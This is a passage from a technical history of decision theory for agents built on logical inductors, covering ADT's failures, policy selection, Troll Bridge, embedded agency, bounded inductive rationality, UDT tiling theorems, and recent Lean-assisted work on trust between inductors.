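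ADT also requires a finite list of embedders. For example, a button might always give an electric shock, while the kth embedder in an infinite list predicts k shocks followed by a reward on every later press. After any number of shocks, some surviving embedder still predicts that the next press will give a reward, so the optimistic choice in step 3 keeps the agent pressing forever. A reader suggested penalising complicated embedders, as algorithms for choosing among infinitely many slot machines do, but nobody worked out whether this would solve the problem.

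### The box Omega expects you to leave

The original paper on ADT contained a theorem that an agent optimising for an embedder does at least as well in it as every agent on its list. The theorem is false. Its proof assumed that a mixture of two equally good strategies is as good as either one. This assumption fails in a game where the agent must make the same move as an opponent who chooses with the same probabilities. Always going left earns 1, and so does always going right, but the agent in the paper mixes equally good strategies half and half, so it matches its opponent only half the time and earns 0.5.

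The 2018 version of ADT has a problem that is harder to dismiss than that failure, which could be put down to how the agent breaks ties. The problem doesn't affect the original paper, whose theorem concerns a limiting agent that Omega may be unable to compute. There are two boxes, one plain and one shiny, and you may take one. Omega predicts which box an agent using your decision theory would take and puts $1,000 in the other. You also value the shiny box itself at $10.

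Let s be the probability that the agent takes the shiny box, and suppose Omega is always right. The $1,000 is then in the plain box with probability s and in the shiny one with probability 1 − s. The agent compares two fixed choices:

- always taking the shiny box is worth $10 + $1,000 × (1 − s)
- always taking the plain box is worth $1,000 × s.

The shiny box looks better when s is low, so the agent takes it more often, and the plain box looks better when s is high. The two are equal when 1,010 − 1,000s = 1,000s, which gives s = 0.505, and each fixed choice is then worth $505. But the agent never finds the $1,000. It gets $10 on 50.5% of days and nothing on the rest, an average of $5.05 a day.

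More experience doesn't help, because the agent has no false beliefs to correct. The box it left each day did contain $1,000, as anyone can check afterwards. Other decision theories that evaluate actions by substituting them into a function can fail in the same way.

The problem is fair by the original ADT paper's definition, though a natural objection is that Omega has singled out one decision theory for punishment. The paper counted a problem as fair if any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff, and here anyone who takes the plain box gets whatever is in it.

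The 2018 version of ADT used a different test, under which an embedder is regret-free if an agent optimising for it never expects, in the long run, that it would have earned more by optimising for some other embedder. The two-box problem fails this test because an agent deluded into always choosing the plain box would average $505. A variant in which Omega predicts whoever is actually choosing passes, and every predictable agent in it gets either nothing or $10. However, an environment that reliably punishes some other decision theory can still be regret-free. If the test were made relative to the agent in question, ordinary games could count as unfair for very simple agents.

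### Two ADT agents play chicken

Without the theorem, there was still a weaker conjecture that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, ADT does at least as well in the long run as an agent that optimises for any one embedder that keeps passing the filter. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) showed a month later that this conjecture is false, using the game of chicken as a counterexample.

Two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves gets 0.8, one who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and both get 0 if neither swerves. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* had already argued that two ADT agents would both go straight in this game, though the argument turned out to depend on which embedders one allows. The counterexample needs only two embedders. Each driver can swerve, go straight, or use a private random number generator to swerve 90% of the time.

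- The copy embedder puts the substituted agent in both cars. The best choice is to swerve 90% of the time, which earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.
- The delusion embedder puts it in one car and leaves an ordinary ADT agent in the other. Going straight then earns whatever the probability is that ADT swerves.

If one substitutes ADT itself, both embedders describe the real game, so both pass the filter. But ADT can't settle on either. If it always used the copy embedder, its opponent would swerve 90% of the time, and going straight would be worth 0.9 under the delusion embedder. If it always used the delusion embedder, that value would fall to about 0.8, and the copy embedder would look better.

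ADT appears to balance by using the copy embedder on 90% of days. It then swerves with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both embedders yield 0.81. But the two drivers run the same program, so they use the delusion embedder on the same days, and on those days they crash. They average 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.729. An agent that optimised only for the copy embedder would get 0.81.

Agent Simulates Predictor has a similar pair of embedders, though the agent loses little there. One embedder substitutes the agent into both the prediction and the choice, and the other only into the choice. Once ADT one-boxes more than 99.9% of the time, taking both boxes is worth over $1,000,000 under the second embedder. The same balancing should leave the agent one-boxing on about 99.9% of days, with an average payoff of about $999,000.

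*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* repairs the theorem with stricter filters. One compares the payoff an embedder gives for a substituted agent with the payoff it gives for ADT itself, conditional on ADT doing what that agent does. In chicken, the delusion embedder gives a payoff of 0.81 for going straight. Conditional on ADT using that embedder and going straight, the other driver also goes straight and the payoff is 0. The filter multiplies the difference between the two payoffs by the probability that ADT makes the choice, since conditional expectations are unreliable for choices it almost never makes. The title refers to the requirement that substituting an action (the causal approach) and conditioning on it (the evidential approach) agree.

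If an embedder for the true environment passes the stricter filters, and the inductor learns that embedder's payoffs well enough, ADT's average shortfall against an agent optimising for that embedder tends to 0. The proof covers a finite list of embedders. A growing list needs tolerances that shrink faster as embedders are added, but if they shrink too fast, the true embedder fails the filters too. Nobody has a useful bound on how soon the true embedder would pass, and the rate might not be computable.

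The repair also removes ADT's main attraction. A comment on the post points out that the inductor's ordinary conditional expectations can serve as an embedder, and that this embedder always passes. A rival embedder must agree with it about the action the rival recommends, so the rival can't offer more than the best action already does. ADT then does what LIDT would do, including taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor can't foresee exploration. The commenter knew of no example in which the repaired theory beats LIDT.

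### Is Agent Simulates Predictor fair?

Whether that is much of a loss depends on whether an agent should one-box against a predictor weaker than itself. Vanessa Kosoy and Demski argued about this in the comments on Finnveden's essay *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019).

Kosoy thought it a mistake to separate making decisions from learning about the world. An agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly learns to take one box because doing so earns it more money. This also works with a weak predictor that learns from the agent's past choices. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores what the agent does, Kosoy expected the agent to take both boxes and was "never convinced" that this version was fair. In the extreme case, a weak predictor could be a program whose only line is "return DEFECT", with a note attached that reads "I am defecting only because I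 know you will defect", and the note would not be a good reason to cooperate with it.

Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak to matter and was willing to drop the purely logical version as a requirement, but the analogy between learning from experience and learning from logic still seemed important to him. Kosoy argued that an agent that cares far more about today than tomorrow should take both boxes on every round, since it comes out ahead by its own values. Demski replied that a predictor like a logical inductor might predict even the first round correctly by studying smaller versions of the problem, in which case an agent that predictably took one box would do better on that round.

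He suggested that the agent could also practise on smaller problems and learn to decide early, while the slower predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy called this "sort of reasonable" and sketched a learning agent that would do it. Her predictor simulates the agent, and succeeds as long as the agent avoids programs that need more computation than the predictor has. The agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates too. They still disagreed about fairness, but both now had a way for the stronger party to benefit from being predictable.

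### Policy selection

Demski had already designed an agent that decides early. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent facing decision n first runs its inductor only to a much earlier stage f(n), such as log n. It uses the prices at that stage to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the prices of day n and returns an action. It then runs the inductor on to day n and applies the policy. With m short for f(n),

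policyₙ = the policy p that maximises 𝔼ₘ[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ]

A(n) = policyₙ(ℙₙ).

The x is there because n may be too large for the early stage to have prices for sentences that mention it. The early stage instead chooses a policy for an unspecified decision x with the same value of f, and the policy can take the real n as input later. The agent also explores by choosing a random policy on days that stage f(n) can't predict. The set of candidate policies grows slowly, because if it grew too fast, the policy that looked best would often be one whose value the inductor had overestimated.

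In Agent Simulates Predictor, suppose f(n) is much smaller than g(n), the earlier day at which the predictor's inductor stops. The predictor can recompute the agent's choice of policy, exploration included, and fill the box accordingly. At stage f(n) the agent doesn't know the prediction, but it can learn that policies of taking one box go with a full box, so they are worth $1,000,000, while policies of taking both are worth $1,000. By day n the agent can calculate what is in the box, just as LIDT can, but it is already following a policy of taking only one. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure of one-boxing, the agent can do slightly better by taking one box a little over 95% of the time.

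Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin works in much the same way. Let the coin be a digit of π that the inductor can compute by day n but not by stage f(n). At stage f(n), the inductor assigns about 50% probability to the digit being even, so a policy of paying $10 on one outcome to receive $100 on the other has an expected value of about $45. The agent therefore pays even after it learns that the digit went against it.

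An updateless agent can also go wrong by paying too readily, and XOR blackmail tests for this. A blackmailer who can predict you sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either your house has termites or you would pay on getting the letter, but not both. Say the chance of termites is 1%, whatever your policy. If your policy is to pay, the letter comes whenever there are no termites, and you lose $990 on average. If your policy is to refuse, the letter comes only when there are termites, and you lose nothing to the blackmailer. An agent using policy selection compares the two policies and refuses.

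The outcome is less clear when two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma. Demski thought each might cooperate with a probability slightly above its estimate that the other will, which pushes both towards cooperation. But this isn't stable, since either player could gain by cooperating slightly less.

For Demski, the early stage plays the role that embedders play in ADT. From the outside, a decision problem is a function that can take different agents as input, but the agent inside it sees only one actual world. The agent recovers something like the outside view by going back to a stage at which it didn't yet know its own choice. Each stage gives a different view, though, and none of them is the correct one.

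### How early is early enough

With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent chooses its policy for day 1,000,000 using the beliefs it had on about day 20. A faster-growing f would give it better beliefs, but it might already have computed the coin by then. With a slower-growing f, the agent can handle muggings with coins that are easier to compute, but it spends more time following policies chosen using the inductor's early, almost uninformed beliefs.

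The right stage also depends on the problem. Suppose someone builds an agent to plant flowers, gives it an arbitrary utility function, and switches it on only after checking that it will plant them. Planting lowers the agent's utility, but by less than never existing would. The agent sees a reason to plant flowers only if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. It can't do this if its deductive process begins with axioms about itself.

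The theory does not determine f. In 2019 Demski contrasted this with a parameter for which a larger value is always better, where one could take the largest feasible value. An f that grows too slowly makes the agent worse. Richard Ngo asked in the comments on the post whether stage f(f(n)) could choose how to use stage f(n), which would then choose how to use day n. Martín Soto replied that more layers give more protection from unwanted knowledge but also give more power to a stage that knows very little. He thought no general solution was possible, because one would have to know in advance which information to ignore, and finding that out requires having already thought about it.

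This seems right as an objection to any universal rule for f, though some choices could work well for the situations an agent is likely to meet. Demski wanted to be guided by human intuitions about what to ignore, because an agent that ignores too much could give up control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that ignores too little could miss chances to cooperate.

### Troll Bridge

No choice of f helps with Troll Bridge, a problem that Demski credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. It gets 5 for staying, 10 for crossing safely, and 0 if a troll underneath blows up the bridge. The troll does this exactly when the agent crosses because it is exploring, so an agent that crosses because crossing looks best is safe.

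Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses on day n, it gets 0".

1. Suppose the deductive process contains a proof of C by stage f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either the policy that looked best told it to cross, or it was exploring.
3. If n is large enough, the inductor at stage f(n) takes account of the proof. It expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so the policy that looks best is to stay.
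4. The agent must therefore be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
5. So if C has a proof by stage f(n), C is true.
6. The agent's proof system can follow steps 1 to 5. By Löb's theorem, it proves C.
7. Once f(n) is late enough to include that proof, the agent stays off the bridge except when it explores, and on those days the bridge does blow up.

An agent might cross safely for a very long time, collecting 10 every day, and then find the proof and stop. Making f grow more slowly only delays the stop, because any f that keeps growing eventually gets large enough for the agent to find the proof. The same argument would stop the agent from crossing even if the explosion left it with 4.99 instead of 0, so the agent is not weighing a small risk against a large gain.

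Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's wealth wanted the agent to cross. Demski answered that if a sentence's price jumps to 1 as soon as it has a proof, this trader loses its influence when the proof appears. He conceded that step 3 might fail if prices move towards 1 quickly but not immediately. He had not checked the proof in detail, but said he would be surprised if the result were much different.

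LIDT and policy selection both rely on exploration, which the troll punishes. Without exploration, a false belief about the $10 could again last forever.

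## "Embedded Agency" and the search for an updateless inductor, 2018 to 2026

By 2018, every way of building an agent on a logical inductor had failed on some decision problem. In *Embedded Agency*, which began as a series of posts that autumn, Demski and Garrabrant argued that these failures came from a more general gap in theories of rational choice. These theories describe agents that stand outside the world they act on, but real agents are part of it.

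"Embedded Agency" compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head and affects it only through a controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice is one more fact about that world, and since she makes only one choice, it isn't clear what it means for that choice to be better than the others. She is also smaller than the world, able to think about and alter herself, and made of the same parts as everything else. An embedded agent is one in Emmy's position. AIXI is like Alexei because it is uncomputable, so none of the computable environments it considers could contain it.

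Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four areas: decision theory, models of a world bigger than the agent, delegation to a successor, and keeping an agent's subsystems from pursuing goals that conflict with its own. Logical uncertainty arises in the first three.

### Keeping a secret from Bob

"Embedded Agency" lists logical counterfactuals and logical updatelessness among the open problems in decision theory. It illustrates the case for updatelessness with a card game. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he assigns probability q to the card being high, his expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q, so he does best to announce his true belief. They play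 only once, and Bob is in another room but is good at working out how Alice thinks.

Suppose Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob announces 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Always hide the card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

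Alice gives up 25 cents by hiding a low card, to save 75 cents in a situation she knows she isn't in. This is a counterfactual mugging with a card in place of the coin. An agent following UDT hides the card, but the theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation it might meet. A Bayesian prior contains all the possibilities from the start, but an embedded agent is too small to hold them all and has to be able to think of new ones, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions.

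The same limit makes logical uncertainty a problem for world-models. Bayesian learning requires an agent to judge how well each hypothesis predicted its observations, which it can't do if it can't work out what the hypothesis implies. Putting a prior on mathematics and conditioning on each new theorem doesn't help, because no computable prior is consistent with every consequence of a rich theory, and the agent's beliefs keep swinging back and forth. Logical induction avoids this, though Demski and Garrabrant call it only "an early attempt". Reflective oracles are an alternative that lets agents reason about each other by giving random answers to paradoxical questions, but the agents still need unlimited computing power.

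An agent that delegates to a smarter successor should be able to trust it without predicting exactly what it will do, which Demski and Garrabrant call Vingean reflection. Similarly, someone visiting a new city plans the drive but not every step, and relies on their future self for the rest. UDT seems to require the opposite, since the earlier, less capable self has to choose a reaction to every possible observation. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that trust their successors because they trust their own proofs. Agents that trust their successors for no reason can put a task off forever, always expecting to do it later. A logical inductor's trust in its own later prices is a start, but it covers only beliefs, not choices.

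### A criterion for choices

LIDT and policy selection both depend on probabilities conditional on things the agent may never do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids these conditional probabilities and applies a criterion similar to logical induction's directly to choices.

In each round their agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, and estimates the reward it will get, between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

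- It does not overestimate. The average of (estimate − reward) over the first T rounds has a limit of at most 0 as T grows.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some set of rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests, must go to −∞ along the rounds in which it promises more than the agent's estimate.

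The agent can therefore go on rejecting an ambitious hypothesis only if following it keeps turning out worse than promised.

One theorem concerns guaranteed payoffs. Suppose an efficient program can, in every round t, compute a number Lₜ and identify an option that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it. Then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. To see why, take the hypothesis that recommends this option and estimates its reward at Lₜ. The option always pays at least that much when taken, so the hypothesis's record never falls below 0, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's own estimates are therefore at least Lₜ. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its long-run average reward is also at least the average of Lₜ.

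With the two banknotes, taking the 10 always pays 1, so the agent takes it in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The wealthy trader trapped LIDT by betting that the 10 would pay badly. A hypothesis can't trap the agent this way because it only makes promises about the option it recommends.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Hypotheses bid by promising rewards, and none can bid more than its wealth. The winner chooses the option, pays what it promised and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for instance 1/(t × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round t. The total allowance per round shrinks toward zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so one that has lost all its money can eventually bid again.

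The theory assigns no reward to options the agent didn't take, and an example shows why. The first option pays ½ for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and prefer the option it didn't choose, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the ½ nearly every time. After each round in which it does, an observer could say that the second option would have paid 1, but the agent gets 0 whenever it takes that option.

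These agents also learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The theorem assumes that one-boxing pays whenever the agent does it, including during tests, so it doesn't apply if the predictor can't foresee the tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, two of these agents can settle into cooperating, but the theory doesn't ensure that they will, because it allows almost any pattern of play in which each player's average payoff is higher than the player could guarantee itself alone.

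The criterion requires an agent to try any option that promises a high enough reward, which is acceptable only because the theory, like LIDT, considers each round separately. The criterion also generally agrees with evidential decision theory, so an agent that follows it has no reason to pay in a counterfactual mugging. Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximising expected utility with an inductor's probabilities instead, but rejected this because of the problem with counterfactuals that Garrabrant had identified. Random exploration would fix that problem, but they didn't think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

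### When would an agent leave itself alone?

An agent that already does what it would have committed to do should not need commitments, and so should have no reason to rewrite itself. This is UDT's main attraction, but for years the claim was only a conjecture. In 2025 Demski and colleagues published the first tiling theorems for UDT that they knew of, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

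There is a short proof that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. It assumes that two policies are worth the same if they produce the same outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it. But UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in one computation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

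UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately, does have to. Suppose that when it sees o, it could take an action m that rewrites its code so that it must respond to another observation, o′, with b. The proof that it has no reason to take m goes roughly as follows.

1. Taking m is worth the same as pretending to take m and then responding to o′ with b anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of responses to o and o′ in which the response to o involves no rewriting.
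3. The agent expects at least as much if it makes the best response to o and then does "whatever the best pair prescribes" on seeing o′, even though it hasn't worked out what that is.
4. It is certain that the best pair prescribes the same response to o′ as UDT 1.0 would choose, and certain that it follows UDT 1.0.
5. So "whatever the best pair prescribes" is what it already expects to do. Taking m is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary response to o.

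The theorem covers only modifications that change a single response. Step 4 assumes away coordination failures like the one with the red and green buttons. Demski and colleagues worry most about step 3, which assumes that the agent won't underestimate how good the best response will be, even if it doesn't know which response is best. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. Inductors are used because computing power is limited, and an agent with limited computing power often lacks this knowledge.

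Step 1 is also open to question. A reader commenting on Demski's earlier essay *In defense of open-minded UDT* pointed out that a decision to bind your successor may be correlated with different things from the successor's own decision. For example, a person programming a new AI system probably reasons much as other people do, but a thousand years later the system, running on a computer the size of Jupiter, might reason more like other superintelligences. Demski agreed that ruling this out was a big assumption but expected any justification of UDT to need a similar one.

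### What a bad prior does

These theorems take the prior as given, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An ordinary agent soon corrects a bad prior by learning, but an updateless agent may never do so. Demski's example in *In defense of open-minded UDT* is an agent that starts out 50% sure it will find itself in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update on what they learn. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse every counterfactual mugging on Earth in order to qualify for it, even though Lizard World doesn't exist and the agent has evidence that it is on Earth.

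UDT can behave strangely even with a reasonable prior. Suppose Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid you $10,000 every week that you would have given up the $100. UDT keeps paying forever, but Demski suspects that most people would begin to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the "coin" were a digit of π.

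He considers treating the choice as a bargain between the two outcomes. Say Omega will come five times, you have $500, and you want to maximise the product of what you end up with in each case. If you pay k times, the product is

(500 − 100k) × (500 + 10,000k).

This is 6.15 million for k = 2 and 6.1 million for k = 3, so you pay twice and then stop. The difficulty, as Demski notes, is that the paying side gets nothing in return and has no reason to bargain.

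Demski and colleagues use another variation to show when an updateless agent should learn. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses. As before, heads means it asks for $10 and tails means it may pay you $100. Suppose it bases the prize on what you would do after seeing these particular tosses. If the probability of heads is now h, paying is worth

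−10h + 100(1 − h),

which is positive when h is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight tosses, h is 9/10 and you should pay. After ten heads in ten, it is 11/12 and you should refuse.

Suppose instead that Omega sets your chance of the prize to the overall probability that you would pay, counting all the practice tosses you might have seen. You should then pay regardless of what the tosses show, because the coin was fair on average before you saw any. In both versions, a UDT agent uses the evidence exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own computations the same way, acting as if it had learned from them unless something in its environment gives it a reason not to. That could limit the damage from an inductor's poor early beliefs.

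### Bayesian logical induction

This requires defining what an inductor observes when it computes. The difficulty in 2017 was that an inductor's later prices do not come from conditioning its earlier prices on anything. Demski and colleagues propose treating the inductor's entire list of prices as the observation, so that a policy specifies how to act on each possible list. But a sentence stating a whole list is far longer than any sentence on that list, so the inductor has no meaningful price for that sentence.

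Sam Eisenstat's unpublished solution, which Demski and colleagues describe, is called Bayesian logical induction. It starts with an inductor ℚ whose prices are consistent with "and", "or" and "not" every day. On any given day, traders deal only in relatively small sentences, so one can set the prices of all the larger ones freely without violating the logical induction criterion. Eisenstat uses this freedom to define a new inductor, ℙ:

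- On small sentences ℙ has the same prices as ℚ, rounded so that there are only finitely many possible price lists each day.
- Conditional on "ℚ's price list on day m will be Q", today's probability for a sentence φ is Q[φ], the price of φ on that list. If the condition specifies lists for several days, the latest one counts.
- Today's prices are an average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by how likely each list is:

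ℙₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ ℙₙ₋₁(ℚₙ = Q) × Q[φ].

If φ costs 50 cents today, for example, there might be an even chance that it will cost 80 or 20 cents tomorrow. When the list turns out to be Q tomorrow, the new prices are the old ones conditioned on that fact. This is an ordinary Bayesian update, so the agent can undo it and return to a prior.

But these rules don't require sensible expectations about price changes. ℙ can assign probability 1 to tomorrow's list being identical to today's. The averaging condition then holds trivially, and ℙ gives probability 0 to any real change. An updateless agent with such a prior would have no reason to prepare for learning anything. The prices of small sentences probably imply that some prices will move, but the construction doesn't make the prices of large sentences consistent with them.

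UDT also needs probabilities for what would happen if the agent responded to a given price list with a given action, and the sentences describing these outcomes are large too. Martín Soto proposed a rule under which belief in a general statement carries over to each of its instances, however long. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some combination of such rules would be enough for a version of UDT 1.0 with a more realistic tiling theorem, but they haven't proved such a theorem.

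### Would updatelessness settle bargaining?

Soto had worked with Demski on an earlier updateless agent built from logical inductors. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he argues that every such agent faces a trade-off. If the agent's action can depend on a piece of information, the agent can respond better to the facts, but others who foresee its response can exploit it.

His main example is chicken. A driver who waits to see what the other does will swerve for anyone who has committed to going straight. Suppose each driver, before thinking much, is 90% sure the other will give way. With the payoffs used earlier, committing to go straight then looks worth 0.9 and swerving 0.8, so both commit and both crash. Thinking longer might have corrected their beliefs, but each had a reason not to, since a driver who concludes that the other is committed will want to swerve.

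An agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because others could exploit that decision too. Soto's work with Demski clarified the trade-off but did not remove it. It left the choice of what to update on as a free parameter, much like f in policy selection.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self still has to decide which later actions may depend on which facts, and agents with different priors will decide differently. This is a good argument against the view that updatelessness alone guarantees cooperation, but it doesn't show that cooperation will usually fail. Soto accepted that most strategic thinking may turn out to be safe. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences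 would converge on the same degree of updatelessness.

Another reader suggested giving up logical updatelessness. An agent could ignore its observations when choosing a policy but use everything it had computed, so it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose money in muggings that depend on digits of π, but the reader doubted these were common. Soto answered that bargaining can produce equivalent situations and other agents might not accept the same restriction.

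### Trust between two inductors

Demski has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. On his page for the MATS mentoring programme, *Abram Demski*, he says he now studies trust between agents that update in the ordinary way. He models the progress of human science and philosophy as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and wants to know when the first should trust the second.

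In mid-2026 Demski and Anson Berns were working on this with AI models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, and using the proof checker Lean to verify the results. They adapted a criterion from philosophy for when to defer to someone else's judgement. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem matches its English description, and several times they found that the two differed substantially. Demski was therefore working through the results and rewriting them himself. Their formal model also leaves out most of what made the earlier agents hard to build. Its agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the model doesn't cover updatelessness or predictions that affect their own truth.
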